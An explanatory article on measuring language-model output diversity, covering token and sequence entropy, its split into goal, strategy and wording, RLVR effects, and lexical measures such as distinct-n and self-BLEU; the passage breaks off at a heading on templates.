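# Measuring language model diversity at the levels of wording, solution strategy and goal

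## Three ways in which a model's answers can differ

Language model diversity is the extent to which a model's answers to the same prompt differ. A large language model rarely gives the same long answer twice. Two answers may differ only in wording, but they may also differ in the strategy used to reach a goal, or in the goal itself. A measure that detects one of these differences can miss the others.

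Measuring diversity is useful in practice because software that picks the best of many candidate solutions gains little when the candidates are all alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also worry, in *Artificial Hivemind*, that people who keep seeing the same few ideas from every chatbot may come to think more alike.

### Sampling and training

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens. Each token becomes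 part of the context for those that follow, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides each score s by the temperature T before the conversion, so that token i has the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 84 to 16 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60 to 40 at 2. At zero, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains.

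A response set is a group of answers sampled from one model for the same prompt. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that diversity is a property of a set rather than of a single item.

Training changes the probabilities from which the decoder draws. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions. For mathematics and code, they often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, an automatic check awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

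Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is average accuracy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses values of k in the hundreds to test whether a model can solve a problem at all.

Rewarding only correctness does not protect variety. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a yes-or-no question for which the correct distribution is 70% yes and 30% no. Training on text teaches the model to reproduce that split. Under RLVR, a model that answers yes with probability p receives an average reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1, so the model learns to always answer yes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that training for high average reward can leave most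 of the probability on a single output. The effect is less clear when several methods lead to the correct answer, because they all earn the same reward, which creates no incentive to drop or keep any of them.

### Wording, strategy and goal

Suppose a language model assistant can search for flights and buy tickets, and someone tells it, "Book me a trip to Rome." Its responses to this request can differ at three levels between runs.

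Wording-level diversity is variation in words, notation, layout or style that doesn't change the method or the outcome. For example, one run might write its plan as a paragraph and another might write the same plan as a numbered list.

Strategy-level diversity is variation in the method used to reach an outcome. For example, a model looking for the cheapest plane ticket may compare airlines in one run, and in another start from a fixed date and look at the flights available that day. Some researchers call this "approach-level diversity".

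Goal-level diversity is variation in the outcome the behaviour aims at. One run looks for the lowest price and another for the shortest journey. Both fit the request, because the traveller did not say which mattered.

A run's result can differ from its goal. A run that aims at the lowest price may end with an expensive ticket because the cheap ones have just sold out. Hydari and Iqbal make a related distinction between differences in a model's text, in the actions an assistant takes and in what happens to the customer. In their main example, a customer-support assistant receives the same message three times. It asks a clarifying question in one run, checks the account in another and recommends passing the case to a human in the third. These different actions may or may not serve the same goal.

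Mathematics offers a cleaner case, because the goal stays put. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a competition problem about a child who has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds towers 8 cubes high, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? The answer is 1,260, and there are at least two ways to get it:

- Arrange all nine cubes and take off the last one. Every tower of eight matches exactly one arrangement of nine, since the colours in the tower reveal which cube is missing. The count is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260.
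- Split the problem by the colour of the missing cube. Leaving out a red cube gives 280 towers, a blue cube 420 and a green cube 560, which add up to 1,260.

A model can write out either method in symbols or in sentences, briefly or at length, and these are differences in wording. The choice between the methods is a difference in strategy. Every correct solution ends at the same number, so researchers can use the problem to study wording and strategy without interference from goals, but they cannot use it to study goals.

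### Where to draw the lines

GPT-5.4, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, solved the cube problem another way. It started from all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways of colouring a tower of eight, subtracted those that used too many cubes of some colour, and corrected for the overlaps. The researchers coded this in the same family as the split by missing colour, because they considered counting the unwanted cases a way of working by cases. Another team could reasonably have counted three strategies instead of two.

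Under one definition, applied separately to each problem, two solutions differ in strategy when they rest on different decisive steps in the reasoning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines strategy without looking at the mathematics. Two answers share a strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and if both react in much the same way to training on the remaining answers. The two definitions overlap in practice. When Huang and colleagues had a language model label the methods in correct solutions to competition problems, training on one solution raised the likelihood of another far more when both used the same method. This is only a tendency, so the two definitions can give different counts of strategies.

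The line between strategy and goal can also shift. Finding the cheapest flight is the goal of a flight search, but only a means for a traveller who wants to save money for a better hotel. Any subgoal is both a means to a larger goal and the end that smaller steps serve, so the three levels exist only relative to a description of the task. Researchers have to state which outcome they treat as the goal and how large a difference in method they count as a change of strategy.

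Which differences count also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts tasks into eight categories, each with its own kind of meaningful difference. For a story, that could be a new plot or setting, not just different vocabulary. In some categories, similar answers are expected, so a low diversity score is not a fault.

### One model or many, by default or on request

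Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within a model from similarity between models. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers by their embeddings, which are vectors computed by a neural network that tend to be close together for texts with similar content. The average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

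Pooling answers from several models hides this distinction. If one assistant always books the cheapest trip to Rome and another always books the quickest, neither varies, but their combined answers look diverse. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found something similar when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time. The models' 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons, such as time as a river or a pickpocket. But 26 of the 37 appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors, and most of those lists came from five models.

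A model's default behavior can also differ from its repertoire, meaning what it can do when asked for variety. Yang and colleagues tested both on 80 competition problems with four leading models of early 2026. When asked only to solve each problem, the models got 95% to 100% right. When asked for several distinct strategies, they recovered between 46% and 69% of the 217 strategies that the researchers had identified in solutions from an online community of human solvers. The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the human list pools the work of many people. The models also found 50 valid strategies that were not on the human list.

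A single request does not elicit every strategy a model can produce. On a subset of 20 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 28 of the 55 human strategies in the original run and 36 in a repeat. After three runs, the best of the four models had found 39 in total.

The diversity of a model's answers also depends on how it is asked. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compares independent sampling with a procedure that shows the model its earlier answers and asks for a new one. On school arithmetic problems, the second procedure raised the share of distinct calculation steps from 33% to 60% for the small model Qwen3-4B, while accuracy slipped from 91% to 87%. Accuracy fell further for the larger Qwen3-14B, from 94% to 73%. A request for variety may also change the answers less than it seems to. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts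 to ask for originality, the embeddings spread out considerably, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Training can narrow the range of strategies a model can produce when prompted, as well as the range it uses by default. Huang and colleagues prompted models late in RLVR and found that distinct strategies had become increasingly hard to reach. A better prompt may therefore fail to restore lost variety, because it can only bring out strategies that the model still has.

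### What "less diverse" can mean

Many researchers report that reinforcement learning makes models less diverse. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) explains why such reports are hard to interpret. A fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over possibilities, can mean that the model has stopped making certain errors, that it has settled on one way of writing out each solution, or that it has lost valid strategies. Only the last is a loss of problem-solving variety, and the first is an intended result of training. In the Rome example, a fall in entropy could also mean that the assistant has stopped looking for short journeys and now always chooses the lowest price.

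The choice of measure can determine whether a trained model looks narrower than its base model. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR-trained models beat their base models at pass@1 but fell behind at pass@k for large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts at each problem. A model is narrower in this sense if it can solve fewer problems, regardless of how many methods it uses on each.

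In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted strategies directly and found that their number can fall while the share of problems solved rises. After RLVR, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 64.4% of a set of olympiad problems within 32 attempts, up from 60.3%. On a separate set of problems, the same model's strategy coverage (cov@16), the expected number of distinct strategies among 16 correct solutions, fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

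Models can also lose diversity at training stages other than RLVR. Peeperkorn and colleagues had two families of open models write stories at each stage of their training. The largest drop in diversity came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### What to ask of a measurement

Three questions apply to every kind of evidence about diversity: what do researchers observe, what might they confuse it with, and how have they checked the evidence? The last two concern validity, which is how well a score measures what it is said to measure.

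An embedding comparison measures the distance between two texts, so it can confuse a change of notation with a change of method. Lee and colleagues give an example with three solutions to one problem. Two of them used the discriminant, which shows how many real roots a quadratic equation has, but worked through the algebra differently. Standard measures rated that pair as more diverse than a pair with different methods and similar notation.

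One check is to ask people. Lee and colleagues had two annotators judge separately whether pairs of solutions shared an approach. The annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, and a language model acting as judge matched the final human labels 85% of the time. Another check is to compare similarity scores with a suitable baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The similarity of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues reported is much closer to that baseline than to the 0.11 or so that is typical of answers to unrelated prompts.

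For an assistant that acts in the world, the evidence is a record of its searches and purchases. The main danger in comparing runs is that the world changed between them. An assistant may have bought different tickets to Rome in two runs only because the fares were different. Fixing the random draws does not prevent this, because fares can still change. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying recorded search results so that every run gets the same flights and prices.

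## Splitting entropy between goal, strategy and wording

Developers commonly track a model's diversity during training by its entropy. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

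Doubling the number of equally likely answers from eight to sixteen raises entropy only from 3 bits to 4. Raising e to the power of the entropy, measured in nats, converts it to an effective number. Van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* that this is the number of equally likely types that would have the same diversity. It is 8 for eight equally likely answers, 16 for sixteen, and 1.84 for the 70–30 choice.

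### Token entropy and sequence entropy

To compute token entropy, researchers take the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step of an answer, average over the steps, and then average over many answers. The model produces these probabilities anyway, so the measurement takes almost no extra compute.

Sequence entropy is the entropy over complete answers, with every possible text as a separate possibility. The link between the two is the chain rule, which holds for any two uncertain quantities A and B:

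H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A).

H(B | A) is the entropy left in B once A is known, averaged over the values of A. Applying the chain rule one token at a time shows that sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies along an answer.

Token entropy is an average per token, so it doesn't reflect answer length. Suppose training halves a model's token entropy from 0.1 to 0.05 bits while its answers grow from 100 tokens to 1,000. Sequence entropy then rises from 10 bits to 50. There are too many possible answers to compute sequence entropy exactly, but averaging −log p(answer) over sampled answers gives an estimate.

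### Separating errors from strategies

Yu and colleagues split sequence entropy in stages, starting with success and failure. Let Y be the model's answer, and let R be 1 if the automatic check accepts the final result and 0 if it does not. The chain rule gives the entropy of the pair in two ways:

H(Y, R) = H(Y) + H(R | Y)

H(Y, R) = H(R) + H(Y | R).

The check always gives the same text the same result, so anyone who knows Y also knows R, and H(R | Y) is zero. Setting the two lines equal leaves

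H(Y) = H(R) + p₊H(Y | R = 1) + p₋H(Y | R = 0),

where p₊ is the probability of a correct answer and p₋ the probability of a failure.

If a model is right half the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over 4 texts and its failures evenly over 16, its total entropy is 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 bits. If training removes all the failures and leaves the four correct texts equally likely, entropy drops to 2 bits, even though the correct answers are as diverse as before.

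A correct result can still rest on faulty reasoning. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, audited correct answers from two trained models and found the logic sound in 92.5% and 93.0% of them. Yu and colleagues therefore set flawed solutions aside before they turn to strategy. Each remaining solution has a strategy, Z. If the text determines the strategy, the same argument gives, for valid correct answers only,

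H(Y) = H(Z) + E[H(Y | Z)].

H(Z) is the strategy entropy, and its exponential is the effective number of strategies. E[H(Y | Z)] is the average entropy of the text within a strategy, which includes variation in wording and in anything else the strategy labels leave out. In the cube problem, for example, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4's subtraction method the same label as the split by missing colour, so switching between the two would add to E[H(Y | Z)] but not to H(Z).

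The labels also have to be consistent. If a judge labels the same solution differently on different occasions, H(Z | Y) is above zero, and Yu and colleagues subtract it from the right-hand side. Without that correction, the judge's inconsistency would be counted as diversity in the model.

Putting the stages together gives

H(Y) = h(p₊) + p₋H(Y | failed) + p₊{h(v₊) + (1 − v₊)H(Y | correct but flawed) + v₊(H(Z) + E[H(Y | Z)])}.

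Here v₊ is the share of correct answers with valid reasoning, and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

Strategy entropy is a very small part of this total. For a model that is correct 40% of the time, with valid reasoning in 93% of those cases, an even choice between two strategies contributes about 0.37 bits. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, recorded an average entropy of 0.45 nats per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solving competition problems. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has a sequence entropy of about 650 bits, so the total would hardly change if training eliminated every strategy but one.

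This also limits how researchers can measure the parts. They can estimate strategy entropy by labelling a set of responses and counting the labels, although small sets tend to give values that are too low. They could then subtract this estimate from the entropy of valid answers to get the wording entropy, which Yu and colleagues did not estimate. Estimating wording entropy first and subtracting it to get strategy entropy would not work, because a 1% error in a total of 650 bits is several times larger than the strategy entropy itself.

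### Adding the goal

Yu and colleagues stop at strategy. The chain rule extends to goals as well, although this extension is plain arithmetic and not a published result. Let G be the goal of a run. The joint entropy of answer, strategy and goal is

H(Y, Z, G) = H(G) + H(Z | G) + H(Y | Z, G),

and also

H(Y, Z, G) = H(Y) + H(G, Z | Y).

Therefore

H(Y) = H(G) + H(Z | G) + H(Y | Z, G) − H(G, Z | Y).

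The subtracted term is the uncertainty about goal and strategy that remains given the complete output. It is zero only if the output reveals both.

Suppose the travel assistant looks for the lowest price in half its runs and the shortest journey in the other half. For each goal it has two equally likely strategies, comparing airlines or starting from a fixed date, and it writes up each strategy in four equally likely ways. If all 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 texts are different, each has a probability of 1/16 and the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, of which 1 comes from the goal, 1 from the strategy and 2 from the wording. Adding these entropies is equivalent to multiplying the effective numbers, a property van Dam uses to separate diversity within groups from diversity between them.

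| What training removes | Goal (bits) | Strategy (bits) | Wording (bits) | Total (bits) | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| All variation in wording | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All variation in goal and strategy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Variation in goal only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Variation in strategy only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Two assistants can have the same total entropy of 2 bits but differ in what varies between runs. One has lost all variation in wording but still books cheap trips in some runs and quick ones in others. The other has lost all variation in goal and strategy, so it always looks for the same kind of trip in the same way and changes only the write-up. The earlier model's entropy also fell from 4 bits to 2 when it stopped making mistakes.

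The example assumes that the text reveals the goal. Suppose instead that one flight to Rome is both the cheapest and the shortest, and that the assistant's messages never mention why it chose that flight. Both goals then lead to the same eight texts. The goal, strategy and wording terms still add up to 4 bits, but the entropy of the output is only 3. The difference is H(G, Z | Y), which is 1 bit. Observers of behaviour often face this problem, because one action can serve several goals.

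### Why individual words do not settle it

It would be convenient to sort the tokens themselves into wording and substance. Papamichalis and Ruane tried a version of this. They drew up a list of 71 connectives, such as "wait" and "thus", and added formatting tokens. If q is the probability that the next token is on the list, then the next-token entropy splits exactly into

H = h(q) + qH(listed tokens) + (1 − q)H(all other tokens).

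The three parts are the uncertainty about whether the next token is on the list, about which listed token it is if it is on the list, and about which other token it is if it is not.

Splitting the entropy shows that the raw figure can be misleading at a single position. In one constructed example, the substance of the next step is nearly certain (0.08 nats), but the words introducing it are not. At another position the substance is much less certain (1.34 nats), yet the raw entropy is lower than at the first. The effect can also be large in real models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, connectives and formatting drove the uncertainty at 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. In GPT-2, a much older model, they drove it at none of those positions.

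Even so, the listed tokens can steer a solution's strategy as well as express it. A model that writes "wait" may be about to abandon its approach. Papamichalis and Ruane found that knowing which connective the reasoning model had written gave 1.16 bits of information about the first substantive token after it. Some of that may be ordinary grammar, since different connectives call for different continuations, so the figure does not show how often a connective changes the strategy, which is a property of the whole solution. But it rules out treating connectives as noise that researchers can delete.

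### Token entropy and accuracy

Yu and colleagues tested whether token entropy tracks performance. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the same 8,000 problems with six RLVR methods, which differ in how they turn rewards into updates. Under one method, GTPO, token entropy fell almost to zero in the first quarter of training. The smaller model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 48.6% before training to 61.0% after it. The larger model's score rose from 36.0% to 71.0%.

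Keeping more entropy did not reliably help either. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the Clip-Cov method ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average over five benchmarks, 27.75%. The related KL-Cov method kept more entropy late in training and averaged 23.35%. At 7 billion parameters, KL-Cov scored highest. Each method had only one training run per model size, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance.

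The GTPO accuracies come from decoding at a temperature of zero, where only the top token counts, so they cannot show a loss of variety. Pass@64 can show one. Although GTPO gave good single answers with near-zero entropy, it had the lowest reported pass@64 at both model sizes (85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% for the base models) and retained the fewest strategies.

Yu and colleagues also compared the token entropy of failed and successful answers, and found it was higher for failures at all 12 endpoints. Failures come disproportionately from hard questions, which could explain the gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 40 to 57 questions per endpoint that had at least eight answers of each kind. Failures again had the higher estimate at every endpoint, and the confidence interval excluded equality at 10 of the 12. Both exceptions were GTPO models, which had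 little entropy left to compare.

A falling entropy curve can reflect rising accuracy rather than lost diversity. If failed answers average 0.6 nats per token and correct ones 0.4, raising accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.52 to 0.46, even if nothing changes within either group.

The way training lowers entropy is equally indifferent to strategy. For a small update, the change in next-token entropy is approximately

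ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δs),

where p is a token's probability and Δs the change in its score. Entropy falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Yu and colleagues checked the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, and it gave the right direction of change in 42. Nothing in it depends on whether the favoured token belongs to a correct answer, a rare method or a stock phrase.

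### When token entropy rises and variety falls

Token entropy can rise while the diversity of final answers falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 answers per question and measured both token entropy and the entropy of the final results, ignoring the reasoning that led to them. After RLVR, the ProRL model's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its final-answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. If these entropies are in nats, the effective number of final answers fell from about 3.7 to 1.9. In a 32-billion-parameter model, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. In three other models, both entropies fell.

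Most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so training should generally reduce the number of distinct final answers a model gives. ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% at the same time. The finding shows that uncertainty about the next token need not produce uncertainty about the final answer, but it doesn't show whether the models used more or fewer strategies.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) addresses that question more directly. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself. The model attempts a problem several times, and the copy is given one of the correct attempts in its prompt. The copy then assigns probabilities to the tokens of the model's attempts, and training moves the model towards those probabilities. This favours answers that resemble the correct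 attempt in the prompt, which is usually a common one. In an idealised analysis, reinforcement learning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct answers, whereas self-distillation can widen the gap between them.

On science questions, self-distilled models had higher token entropy but lower functional diversity than models trained with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. Functional diversity is the rate at which extra attempts solve new problems. For Qwen3-8B, going from 1 attempt to 16 raised the GRPO model's score from 71.9% to 83.6%, but the self-distilled model's only from 72.7% to 78.7%. For Olmo-3-7B, the gains were 22.0 percentage points with GRPO and 6.4 with self-distillation.

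However, the questions were multiple choice, which weakens the link between functional diversity and strategy. A model guessing at random among four options would have a 25% chance of being right on one attempt and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Some of GRPO's advantage could therefore come from choosing different options on different attempts.

A second task avoids this problem. The model had to find a path through a graph in which several chains of words lead away from the start, such as one of birds and another of fruits. More than one chain reaches a target, so the number of different categories across 64 answers is a direct count of the routes the model tries. Adding a reward for variety to GRPO clearly increased that count and improved results on harder graphs, but token entropy was about the same with and without it. Self-distillation produced the fewest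 categories and, this time, the lowest token entropy. Token entropy and diversity were therefore related in opposite directions in the two tasks, so token entropy is a poor guide to diversity on a new task.

### Effective entropy

If much of a model's entropy comes from mistakes, an obvious remedy is to leave the mistakes out. Fu and colleagues define effective entropy as

H_eff = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over correct answers y only.

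They propose it as a training target to replace the usual bonus, which rewards entropy of any kind. They object to that bonus because wrong answers vastly outnumber correct ones. With a bonus of weight β, the ideal solution gives each correct answer e^(1/β) times the probability of each wrong one. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000. If there were a million wrong texts for every correct one, the model would still give a wrong answer about 98% of the time.

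In one training run by Fu and colleagues, a method that gives less weight to updates to unlikely tokens had a sharp rise in token entropy after step 150, while accuracy levelled off or fell. Its effective entropy stayed below that of a simpler method with an ordinary entropy bonus. They conclude that the additional entropy went into wrong answers. That is plausible, but effective entropy is not independent evidence for it, because the measure depends on accuracy.

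The dependence follows from the definition. If a is the probability of a correct answer, then

H_eff = aH(Y | R = 1) − a log a.

Effective entropy is the correct-answer part of the success-and-failure split in Yu and colleagues' formula, including its share of H(R). Consider a model that is right half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over eight texts. Each text has a probability of 1/16, so effective entropy is 8 × 1/16 × 4 = 2 bits. A model that is always right but has only four texts, each with a probability of 1/4, also scores 2 bits. If the first model became always right with the same eight texts, its score would rise to 3 bits even though its correct answers were no more varied.

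Effective entropy also counts texts, not methods. Eight wordings of a single proof score as high as eight different proofs.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that strategy needs a separate measurement, and they measured it on the 441 MATH500 problems that two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model each solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. For each problem, they drew exactly eight correct solutions per version and grouped them by strategy using embeddings. Without a fixed number, a more accurate model would supply more correct solutions and so more chances to find a rare strategy. The effective number of strategies was 1.97 after training with GRPO alone and 2.24 when training also rewarded effective entropy. The comparison excludes problems that either version solved fewer than eight times, so it provides little evidence about the hardest ones.

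## Counting words and phrases

Lexical measures count how often words and phrases recur in a set of answers, on the assumption that a more diverse set has less repetition. They require only the text, whereas token entropy requires the model's probabilities.

### The main measures

The simplest measure of diversity in wording is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Psycholinguists used the ratio in the 1940s to assess the speech of children with communication disorders (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, 2022).

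Distinct-n extends the ratio to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to study chatbots that often gave the same safe replies. Four stock replies, including "I don't know", made up 32% of one baseline model's responses.

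Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) is a correction for length that Liu and colleagues proposed. It divides the number of different words, N, by the number that would turn up if a program drew all C words of the answers at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

Each draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, so ((V − 1)/V)^C is the chance that the word never appears.

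Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a standard machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference translations. For texts of equal length, BLEU-4 is (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4), where pₙ is the share of the text's n-grams that the references contain. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) turned BLEU into a diversity measure by scoring each of a model's answers with the other answers as references and averaging the scores, so a high self-BLEU means low diversity.

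The compression ratio is the size of all the answers joined together, divided by their size after compression. The usual program, gzip, replaces a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and gets a higher ratio. Some papers, such as *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), invert the ratio, so a higher value means less repetition.

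### A wrong ranking, worked by hand

Suppose a model gives three answers when asked to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0:

1. Solve the equation by factoring to get 2 and 3.
2. Split the quadratic into two brackets, giving 2 and 3.
3. Solve the equation by graphing to get 2 and 3.

Answers 1 and 2 use the same method, rewriting the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. Answer 3 uses a different one, drawing the curve and reading off where it crosses the axis.

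Each answer has ten words and therefore nine bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), so any two answers have 18 between them. Answers 1 and 2 share only "2 and" and "and 3", which leaves 16 different bigrams and a distinct-2 of 16/18 = 0.89. Answers 1 and 3 share seven bigrams, which leaves 11 different ones and a distinct-2 of 11/18 = 0.61.

| Answers compared | Method | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU-4 |
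|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Same | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Different | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

All three measures rate the two paraphrases as more diverse than the two methods. This ranking is right for wording but backwards for strategy. In longer solutions, a new method often brings new vocabulary, so the ranking will not always be wrong about strategy. But a count of words cannot show whether the vocabulary differs because the method changed or only because the solution was rephrased.

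### Length and number of samples

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat and new ones become rarer. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) describes this with Heaps' law, under which a text of N words contains about K × N^β different words, where K and β are constants and β is normally below 1. If β were 0.5, a text four times as long would have half the ratio. Pooling more answers also lowers the ratio, so the same model looks less diverse with 64 samples than with 16.

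Li and colleagues divided by the number of words to avoid favouring long answers, but this favours short ones. Liu and colleagues compared ten methods for training chatbots and found two with the same distinct score, although their replies averaged 9.9 and 8.7 words. The longer replies had a higher EAD score, and human raters also judged them more diverse. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.42 for distinct and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on another. The raters were told to judge diversity by the use of different words and to allow for length, so this agreement doesn't show how well either score measures the diversity of ideas.

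EAD also changes the score very little for a typical response set. Sixteen solutions of about 190 words each contain roughly 3,000 words. If 3,000 words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used, about 2,857 of them would be different, so the adjustment raises the score by only 5%. For bigrams, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) replaces the vocabulary size V with V², roughly 930 million, and the adjustment has almost no effect.

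A more direct remedy is to compare equal amounts of text. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) draws 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's output. The moving-average type-token ratio is computed by taking the ratio within a sliding window, often of 50 words, and averaging over all window positions. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps the full texts but ranks each story only against stories of the same length in a reference collection of 800,000.

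*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) deals with length and sample size together. It takes the first 128 or 512 words of each correct answer and computes the Jaccard distance between the bigram sets A and B of every two answers to a question:

distance = 1 − (bigrams in both A and B) / (bigrams in A or B).

Averaging over pairs, and then over questions, keeps questions with many correct answers from counting more than others. But the ranking is still wrong: the distance is 1 − 2/16 = 0.88 for the two paraphrases above and only 1 − 7/11 = 0.36 for the two methods.

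Comparing models on equal amounts of text can still be unfair, because which one scores as more diverse can depend on the amount. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the final model used more distinct words than the original. In samples of 13,000 words it used 24% fewer, and in the longest samples 43% fewer. The word "the" had dropped from 4.9% to 1.8% of the text, so short samples contained less repetition even though the vocabulary had shrunk. Reporting scores at several lengths would reveal such a reversal.

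Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of samples, even if the model stays the same. The original version uses all the other answers as references at once, so each extra answer gives an n-gram another chance to match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that Zhu and colleagues did not make clear how many sentences they used. Averaging BLEU over pairs of answers removes this dependence, but papers use the name self-BLEU for both versions.

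### Tokenisation and formatting

Before counting, a program has to split the text into units, and the choice of units can affect the score more than the method of solution does. Suppose a model gives answer 1 twice, and bolds the 2 and the 3 with asterisks the second time. If the program splits at spaces and keeps the markup, three of the nine bigrams in the second copy count as new. Distinct-2 is then 12/18 = 0.67, higher than the 0.61 for factoring and graphing.

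Choosing a unit to count is harder in languages written without spaces. Srivastava computed an entropy from the frequencies of characters and of the model's own tokens in the same Chinese texts. At one setting, self-training lowered the character entropy but raised the token entropy by 3.61 bits. English can pose a similar problem at high temperatures, where *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) found many non-word strings with no spaces between them.

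Researchers can strip the markup, convert notation to one standard form and use the same tokeniser for every model they compare. They need to report these choices, since different choices will produce different scores.

### High scores for nonsense

A random string of words hardly ever repeats a phrase, so it gets a distinct-2 close to 1. Srivastava's self-trained models came close to this extreme. When the training text was sampled at a temperature of 1.5, the final model used more than three times as many different words as the original, but its perplexity on a human-written novel, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 110 times higher.

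The mismatch can also appear between working systems. Li and colleagues compared their best chatbot with an older translation-based system on Twitter conversations. The older system scored higher on distinct-2 (0.35 against 0.27), but human judges preferred the chatbot's replies.

The usual remedy is to measure diversity only among answers that pass a quality check. In mathematics, researchers can keep only the answers with a correct final result. For stories and conversation, they need a separate quality score alongside the diversity score.

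### Templates

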